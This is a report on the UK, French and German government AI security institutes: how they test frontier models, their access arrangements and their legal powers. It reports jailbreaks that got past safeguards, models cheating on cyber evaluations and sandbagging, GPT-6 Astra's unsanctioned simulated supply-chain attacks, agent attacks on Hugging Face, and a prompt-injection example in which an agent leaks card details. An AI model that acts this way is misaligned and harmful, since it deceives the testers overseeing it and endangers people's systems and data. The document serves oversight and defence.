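# Government AI security institutes in the UK, France and Germany: mandates, staffing and cooperation

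## What is a national AI security institute for?

A national AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers on their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. France announced INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025. Germany launched its AI Safety and Security Institute, AISI Deutschland, on 31 August 2026. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists others in the United States, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, and one at the European Union.

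None of the three European institutes can require a company to hand over a model, which is a weakness because private companies, most of them American, own the most capable models.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the term has no fixed threshold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's plan for its institute, called it contested and used it for systems at the cutting edge. The plan also gave the institute a remit over narrow systems, which do one specific task, if they could do great harm.

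An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can try to break into a server as well as explain how to do it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. To measure capability, testers often weaken the safeguards and give the model tools and an open internet connection because, as Wählisch explains, ordinary conditions would hide some of what it can do. To measure the safeguards, they leave them on and try to get past them. A New York Times reporter watched UK AISI staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The Indian Express carried the article as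 *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

Such work describes the model without giving a verdict on it. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test and might miss the limits of a model's capabilities. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because a successful attack proves that the attack works, while a failed one may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas.

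Pre-deployment access is permission from a developer to test a model before its public release. Testing at this stage is useful because the developer can still fix the problems that testers find. Fixing them is harder after release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it, and nobody can recall the copies.

Safety and security are the most troublesome pair of terms because their meanings have shifted. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. AI security meant protecting the AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Under those definitions, a terrorist getting weapons advice from a chatbot was a safety problem. In the German division of tasks, security covers attack and misuse while safety covers unintended harm, so the same case is a security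 problem. In June 2026, Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* drew the distinction more loosely, between cyberattacks and models that become dangerous to humanity.

### Why a government wants its own testers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does. In 2023, they had no common standard for testing them. According to the UK government, only a few private organisations were then evaluating the most advanced models, large AI companies did most of this work internally, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

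Three years later, a House of Commons committee heard much the same from developers, who assured it that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, told the New York Times that companies cannot be left to "mark their own homework".

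A minister who must decide whether to warn the banks, fund a defence programme or draft a law therefore needs technical advice from someone other than the seller. Universities and private testing firms can supply some of it, but some questions require secret knowledge. For example, few people outside a state's defence laboratories can safely judge whether a model's answer about a chemical weapon would work. This was part of the UK government's case for a public body. The government also thought the institute could act as a go-between for rival developers, since competition law and trade secrets limit what they can tell one another about dangers they have found.

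How much an institute closes the gap depends on how much access developers give it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge UK AISI highly effective but say it relies on the companies' goodwill. Wählisch sees a distortion in this, because an institute that criticises a developer too sharply may lose access to the next model, while the developer can cite the government's tests in its own publications without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the fixes adequate. Neither piece documents a case in which an institute softened a finding for this reason, so the distortion remains only a plausible incentive.

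### What the institutes do, and what they leave to others

These institutes differ from ordinary advisory councils because they test AI systems. The UK government named four areas for its institute at the start: capabilities that help malicious users, for instance in cybercrime or biology; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, meaning abilities that would let a system escape its overseers, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself.

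The institutes do research as well as testing because the testing methods are still new, and nobody yet knows how to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They work on better tests and better safeguards.

Both exist to advise government. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that UK AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute published its briefing letter to him at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

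Institutes also help write technical standards, mostly voluntary ones, and exchange findings with their counterparts abroad. The agreement that UK AISI and the Australian institute reached in May 2026 is typical. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* lists sharing information on frontier capabilities, working together on evaluation practice and possibly exchanging staff.

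Most institutes lack the licensing and enforcement powers that the public might expect them to have. Developers do not need their approval to release a model, and the UK government stated in 2023 that its institute would not be responsible for release decisions. If one of these institutes finds a dangerous capability, it cannot make the company strengthen a safeguard, delay a launch or submit the model for further testing.

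Emergency response is the third gap. The UK government announced only on 12 October 2026 that a ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents with AI agents. By then, frontier models had hacked several organisations during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

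One reason to keep an institute weak is that companies will show it less if they expect a fine. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that German interest groups have argued for keeping the new institute separate from regulators so that developers will trust it and cooperate.

Even those who want legal powers over AI developers tend to accept that a body other than the institute should hold them. The Commons committee counted ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, require incident reports or halt unsafe development. It asked for a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, to hold these powers. Australia's government announced a similar split on 10 November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator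 would enforce the rules and the existing institute would supply technical expertise.

Separating the institute from the regulator may protect developers' trust less than its advocates hope. If the regulator uses the institute's findings as evidence, a developer has the same reason to be guarded with both. The developer's goodwill would matter less, though, if it had a legal duty to grant access.

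### From a British taskforce to the Seoul statement

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. The taskforce became a permanent institute that November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

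The model spread through a second summit. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union endorsed the one-page *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government, which published the text, presented it that day as an agreement committing nations to work together on an international network of publicly backed institutes.

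The statement's wording is softer than the announcement. The signatories "commend" the work of creating or expanding such institutes and describe the network as an ambition. They declare a shared intent to make their testing methods compatible, which "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. The statement is annexed to the Seoul Declaration, in which the participants "support" existing efforts to set up institutes. None of them committed to founding one, and the statement gives no date or sum of money.

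Pralle and colleagues interpret Germany's decision of 8 June 2026 to found an institute as the implementation of its Seoul commitment. That is politically fair, but the decision came more than two years after Germany signed the Seoul statement, which set no deadline.

### What the changes of name altered

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. He insisted that its work would not change. However, the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the institute's evaluation topics in 2023 had included biased outputs and discrimination. It also announced a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and closer ties with defence scientists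 and the NCSC.

Loss of control stayed in scope. Ten days later, Kyle told MPs in a written statement that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's mission on social harms but not on catastrophic risks.

The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a body that would still assess safety and vulnerabilities but pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI. The task list in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* keeps voluntary agreements with developers and directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks".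 It gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples and does not mention loss of control.

The American institute's mandate also includes assessing adversaries' AI systems and the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A European institute that works with it on testing therefore has a partner that is also charged with resisting the kind of rules European governments write.

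The centre was renamed again in 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This time only the vocabulary seems to have changed. The centre's budget is a better guide to its standing. The Associated Press puts it at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what UK AISI receives.

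### Why demand rose in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it feared people would use it to attack computer networks. Anthropic reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. The company said one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years, and many others were ten or twenty years old. The model could also write code to exploit the flaws when a user directed it to.

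Anthropic made these statements about a product it sells. It published technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already repaired, which was sensible because the rest would have helped attackers. Governments therefore had to trust the larger claim or test the model themselves. UK AISI could test it and published findings within six days of the announcement, while the German government at first had no access.

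In Germany, Mythos set off a public debate about attacks on the financial system, and in June the National Security Council decided to found an institute. Mythos probably explains the timing and emphasis of that decision better than it explains the idea of an institute, because Germany had already signed the Seoul statement in 2024 and a group of researchers had proposed a design for a German institute in October 2025. To Pralle and colleagues, the decision seems to refer mainly to the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models, a narrower focus than the earlier plans had.

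On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### The three institutes side by side

UK AISI moved from the science and technology ministry to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, with the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026. Invest in Berlin reports that two German ministries jointly set up AISI Deutschland, which for now draws on staff from two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for security and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) for safety.

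| | UK AISI | INESIA | AISI Deutschland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date | November 2023 | January 2025 | Decision 8 June 2026, launch 31 August 2026 |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | General secretariat for defence and national security, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Digital ministry and interior ministry |
| Legal form | Unit within a ministry | Joint structure of existing state bodies, without legal personality | "Virtual" institution within BSI and Bundesnetzagentur; permanent form open |
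| Power to compel developers | None | None of its own | None; non-regulatory mandate |

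## How does the UK institute test models, and what can it do with the results?

UK AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its first Frontier AI Trends Report.

### Mandate and place in government

The AI Security Institute now covers more than the four areas it began with in 2023. Two subjects on its own list from mid-2026 concern misuse: how much a model helps with cyberattacks, and how well its safeguards stop people from abusing it. Three more concern how models behave. In alignment research, staff examine whether a system reliably behaves as its makers intend. In control research, they look for ways to oversee a system that does not. In autonomy research, they test whether a model can do AI research alone, copy itself or evade attempts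 to control it. The list also includes AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as critical sectors adopt the technology. The institute also tests for chemical and biological misuse.

Some of this work happens outside the institute. In February 2026, its Alignment Project announced its first 60 research projects, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million.

The UK government moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Later statements are consistent with this. In September, for example, a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered for the institute when newspapers reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from it, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The institute's website was out of date in October, still describing it as a directorate of the Department for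 Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had ceased to exist. Three departments had taken over DSIT's work, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page.

The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, whose office also gained a new AI Taskforce to lead the government's overall AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, would give up those full-time posts at the end of September and become the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser.

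This closeness helps the institute's findings reach the top of government quickly. It also leaves the institute dependent on the prime minister of the day, who can move a unit of a ministry far more easily than a body that Parliament set up by law.

### Agreeing on access and choosing a risk

UK AISI needs the developer's consent to evaluate an unreleased model. It has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026.

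The terms affect how thoroughly the institute can test a model, as well as how early. For tests of safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025, OpenAI provided prototypes of safeguards it had not made public, its internal policy guidance and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. OpenAI staff also did custom work to make this access possible and secure. The company described the arrangement as a continuing collaboration, not tied to any single launch.

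Open-weight models are simpler to test because the institute can download them without permission. In 2026 it tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use the gap as a rough estimate of how long a dangerous ability stays behind a company's controls before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

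Testers must also decide which dangers to look for. In its 2024 approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) planned to focus pre-deployment tests where it could add the most value. For misuse, it wanted to estimate a model's counterfactual impact, or how much more a malicious person could do with the model than without it. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook may score well on a knowledge test but add little danger, since the information is already available. A better sign of danger is whether a model enables untrained people to do things they couldn't do before. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reported that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.

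### Building the tasks

Staff then turn the risk into tasks with results they can check. In its early work, the institute asked models hundreds of questions and scored the answers automatically. For cybersecurity, it soon moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden text called the flag. These challenges have four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical non-experts to those for experts.

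Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). A real attack on an organisation requires many such skills in sequence, on several machines. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses that a model must attack from start to finish.

The AI Security Institute says that building its test suites across all subjects took thousands of hours. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, according to techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body. This is reasonable, since a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass them, but it means that outsiders cannot verify all of the institute's work. The institute has reduced that problem somewhat by publishing its testing software, Inspect,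 and many of its less sensitive tests.

### Running and scoring the tests

Staff measure capability on versions of a model with fewer guardrails and test the safeguards separately. One measure of a safeguard is how long expert testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. DSIT reported that this time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, though testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. These times may overstate the protection, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

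In a capability test, testers give the model tools, a scaffold (the software that lets it use those tools over many steps) and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. They repeat each task because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. The institute found that raising the token budget changes a model's measured capability and even how fast the whole field seems to advance, so a score describes a model at a given budget.

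The number of flags a model captures can misrepresent its skill. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that a model obtained the result by a route the testers did not intend. This can make a model look more skilled than it is. A model can also look less skilled by hiding what it can do, which is called sandbagging, and the institute has tried ten methods of detecting this. Staff also read the transcripts of a model's work, because the final score does not show how the model reached it.

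Most of these tests show what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Other tests check whether it would attack without being told. On 28 September 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a victim through software or services it relies on. Ministers need both kinds of result because a model's capability doesn't show how often it will misbehave, and the damage it might do depends on both.

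### A worked example: "The Last Ones"

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results of its first tests of the Anthropic model that alarmed governments in April 2026. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The harder test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack starts after the intruder has gained access and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Testers told the model to attack and gave it up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

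Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of that range, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

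The AI Security Institute then received a later version of the same model. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the results for this version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
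| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65% (95% confidence interval), and chance alone could produce the difference between three and six successes. There is better evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable: it completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, and its cyber results were stronger overall. For policy, the first complete attack matters more than the exact success rate, because an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent.

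On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The range has no active defenders and lacks security tools that real companies often use, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has gained access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

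A minister can use that conclusion to decide whom to warn. It supports the institute's advice that poorly protected organisations should install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep good logs. It does not show whether a bank or power grid would withstand an attack, or how likely anyone is to attempt one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that some sceptics pointed to a gap between tests and harm, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That objection was fair in the summer but looks weaker now. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He did not attribute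 those attacks to particular models, so the figure cannot confirm what the tests predicted.

### How fast the abilities are growing

A single result soon goes out of date, so the institute also tracks a trend. For each task in its narrow cyber suite, it estimates how long a human expert would take. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From each model's successes and failures, it calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

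In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. The revised rate multiplies the time horizon by about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the earlier rate.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is unclear because the test had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth when testers removed the token limit. In May, the institute could not tell whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

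The estimate is otherwise fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out. The institute calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering tasks. The research firm Lyptus found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, using a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement makes rapid growth hard to dispute, although all three estimates use human working time as the measure of difficulty and would share any flaw in it.

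Officials can drop these qualifications when they repeat a finding. In April 2026, ministers sent an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats. The official notice, published on WiredGov as *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, credited the institute with finding that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. In May, the institute gave its February estimate as 4.7 months, and that figure described only the length of certain cyber tasks in a constrained test. The letter's practical message was sound, but a reader could easily have concluded that AI in general was becoming twice as capable every four months.

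### What happens to a finding

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's work with developers: to inform governments about risks, and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. The institute therefore advises ministers and tells developers about weaknesses they can fix.

The institute helps companies improve their safeguards and later tells the public how good those safeguards are. It has no commercial stake in that assessment, but it does have some interest in showing that its help worked.

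UK AISI can take its advice to the top of government, as it did in a letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026. According to The Straits Times, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also warned that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer. Burnham cited the letter to MPs the next day and proposed an international agreement on AI for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He called for four guardrails, including independent expert oversight, according to the Associated Press.

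In 2024, techUK reported that the institute would publish parts of its results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. The institute may therefore have found problems with a model even if it has published no warning about it.

The institute also avoids telling ministers which laws to pass. DSIT stressed that the Trends Report was not intended to recommend policy. The institute is more willing to give advice on technical matters. In October 2026 it set out the practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed, and said it would develop them with industry.

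No British law lets the institute or the AI minister order a company to follow such advice. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, used a speech that month to urge developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the model was already public when the institute published its findings on unsanctioned attacks. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for those findings.

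The government has more control over its own computers. Narayan said that two pilot projects using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. He also said that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a vulnerability from 50 days to eight. If attackers' tools are improving as quickly as the institute's tests suggest, fixing vulnerabilities faster is one of the most useful things a minister can do without new legislation.

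### What developers have changed

Several accounts describe developers changing their systems after the institute's tests. Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, access to successive versions of its defences. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that key findings from the work helped it strengthen its tools against malicious use.

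OpenAI's case is similar. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in both companies' models. According to NIST, both companies then described "concrete security improvements" that followed from research and evaluations that CAISI carried out with the British institute.

These cases are good evidence that government testers can find weaknesses that developers missed, but weaker evidence that they can influence a company that does not want to change. The accounts come from the companies and government bodies involved, all of which benefit if the cooperation looks successful. The improvements also served the developers' interests, since no company wants criminals to misuse its product. None of the accounts describes a company postponing a release because of the institute's results.

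Companies sometimes choose to slow development. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The Associated Press, which reported the delay, did not link it to any finding by UK AISI.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

Calls for a statutory footing combine two proposals, either of which Parliament could adopt alone. The more modest one would give the institute a legal existence of its own, so that a prime minister could not easily move or dissolve it. The other would create legal powers over developers, such as a right to test models before release.

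The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning UK AISI into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. It argues that AI companies' commitments to restrict dangerous development are still voluntary and that the sector remains unregulated.

The shortage of expertise is another reason for some central authority. Britain leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, each responsible for its own sector. The Tony Blair Institute sees merit in this approach in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, but notes that many of those regulators lack the resources, powers and technical knowledge they would need. It suggests that frontier AI may require a more centralised approach. UK AISI already has much of the knowledge that a new regulator would have to acquire.

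In 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, a committee of the UK Parliament asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering statutory requirements. That September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

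Defenders of voluntary testing can point to the quality of the access it has given the institute. A law could require a developer to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make engineers build custom tools for the testers, share unfinished safeguards and discuss weaknesses frankly. The institute has even tested the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI systems. A developer that expected the testers to fine it might give them only the access the law required. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

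It is uncertain how much a law would reduce companies' cooperation, because Britain has never legally required them to provide access. OpenAI gave deep access under a voluntary arrangement, but a legal duty would not necessarily have prevented this. A company that wants help finding weaknesses would still want it if access were mandatory.

Another difficulty with a power to block releases is that Parliament or a regulator would need to decide what test result is bad enough to stop a launch. Three completed attacks in ten on an undefended network are worrying, but they do not show what would happen on a defended one. A fixed threshold would also quickly become outdated, because the newest models reached the limit of the narrow cyber suite within months of the February estimate.

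According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before launch, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. The time limit protects developers from endless delay, though the bill's reliance on expert judgement gives the testers considerable discretion.

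On present evidence, the case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for a power to stop releases. Compulsory access doesn't require agreement on what level of danger is unacceptable, and it would address the weakness exposed by the Mythos 5.1 episode, at least for companies that want to sell in Britain. A power to stop releases would rely on tests that the institute says cannot yet show how a model would perform against a well-defended target.

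## How is the French institute, INESIA, built?

INESIA is the common name that the French government gave on 31 January 2025 to four public bodies that already worked on testing AI. It asked two state offices to steer them. In the founding announcement, reproduced in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, the government promised to bring the four together without creating a new legal structure.

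The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), acting for the prime minister, steers INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE). INESIA's members are the national cyber agency (ANSSI), the national research institute for digital science (Inria), the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE), and PEReN, a team of experts on digital platforms that works for several ministries.

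France launched INESIA ten days before an international AI summit opened in Paris. It had signed the Seoul statement eight months earlier but still had no institute when the international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) links the launch date to publicity for the summit and judges the institute less important than the government's publicity implied. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) calls INESIA a first in Europe, which is true only within the European Union, since UK AISI was already more than a year old.

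### What each member contributes

Each of INESIA's steering offices brought in a body it knew well. ANSSI already belonged to the SGDSN, and the DGE handled PEReN's administration and finances. Inria and LNE are public establishments with their own management. They had signed an agreement on AI evaluation within days of the Seoul statement. They planned to guide research, create tests and set up the infrastructure to run them.

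ANSSI knows how attackers break into computer systems and how to stop them. For the Paris summit it published *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of the cyber risks of AI. Experts from the other three INESIA members contributed, as did the data protection authority and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. Several foreign agencies, including Germany's BSI, co-signed the English version. The members could evidently work together from the start, although ANSSI published the analysis under its own name and much of the work must have preceded INESIA's launch.

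LNE specialises in metrology, the science of measurement. It says it has more than 15 years' experience with AI and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). A laboratory with that record knows how to design a fair test and estimate its margin of error. It may know much less about testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack, which requires expert attackers as well as good measurement.

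Inria contributes research, which matters because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. PEReN, which answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, contributes people who analyse digital services for the state. According to LeMagIT, PEReN had recently gained recognition for assessing AI risks.

### Legal status, leadership and staff

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts or employ anyone in its own name. If a developer wanted a confidentiality agreement before handing over a model, the state or one of INESIA's members would have to sign it. INESIA is also not a regulator, and LeMagIT expected it to deliver mainly advisory opinions.

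The founding announcement names no director. It assigns the SGDSN and the DGE to organise the work and describes a community of researchers and engineers drawn from the four members, with no separate staff.

INESIA's lack of legal personality probably matters less than its lack of a director and a dedicated team. UK AISI is only a unit within a ministry, but it has a director who can speak for it and employees who work on nothing else. To publish results as quickly as UK AISI did on Mythos Preview, INESIA would first have to decide which member would receive the model, whose engineers would drop their other work and which of the two steering offices would approve the publication.

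### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

INESIA had no detailed common plan in its first year. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes its roadmap for 2026–2027, which contains eleven projects in three themes and a cross-cutting strand. Four projects support regulation and three address systemic risks. The third theme and the cross-cutting strand together account for the other four.

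| Part of the roadmap | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for at least 16 national regulators |
| | Quarterly meetings, run by the DGE, to keep members informed about the EU AI Act |
| | An open-source reference library for assessing detectors of AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
| | SEPIA, on the security of AI products |
| Systemic risks | Evidence on systemic risks |
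| | Evaluation of AI agents |
| | France's place in the international network |
| Performance and reliability | Open challenges on specific evaluation tasks |
| Cross-cutting strand | Monitoring of research, annual science days and a shared testing infrastructure |

National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on AI products, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

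**Systemic risks** are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. INESIA's members want to provide a counterweight to the developers' own analyses. OpenAI and Anthropic each assess these risks with their own methods, and outsiders like the French testing company Giskard have offered a more neutral view of some of them, such as information manipulation. LeMagIT writes that the public must generally rely on the developers for the gravest dangers, including offensive hacking and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. UK AISI's published cyber tests are an important exception.

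INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research projects, list and assess methods of reducing the risks, and build datasets for testing. LeMagIT's account of this groundwork mentions no commitment to test a particular frontier model before its release.

The members plan to follow the same steps for AI agents and may share the results with other institutes, depending on the network's own plans. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because testers must examine a chain of actions as well as an answer. For example, an agent booking a trip may read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and then send the traveller's card details to a stranger. Testers who looked only at the finished booking would miss the theft. Representatives of the network see testing such systems as a major challenge, even though the science of evaluating language models has advanced.

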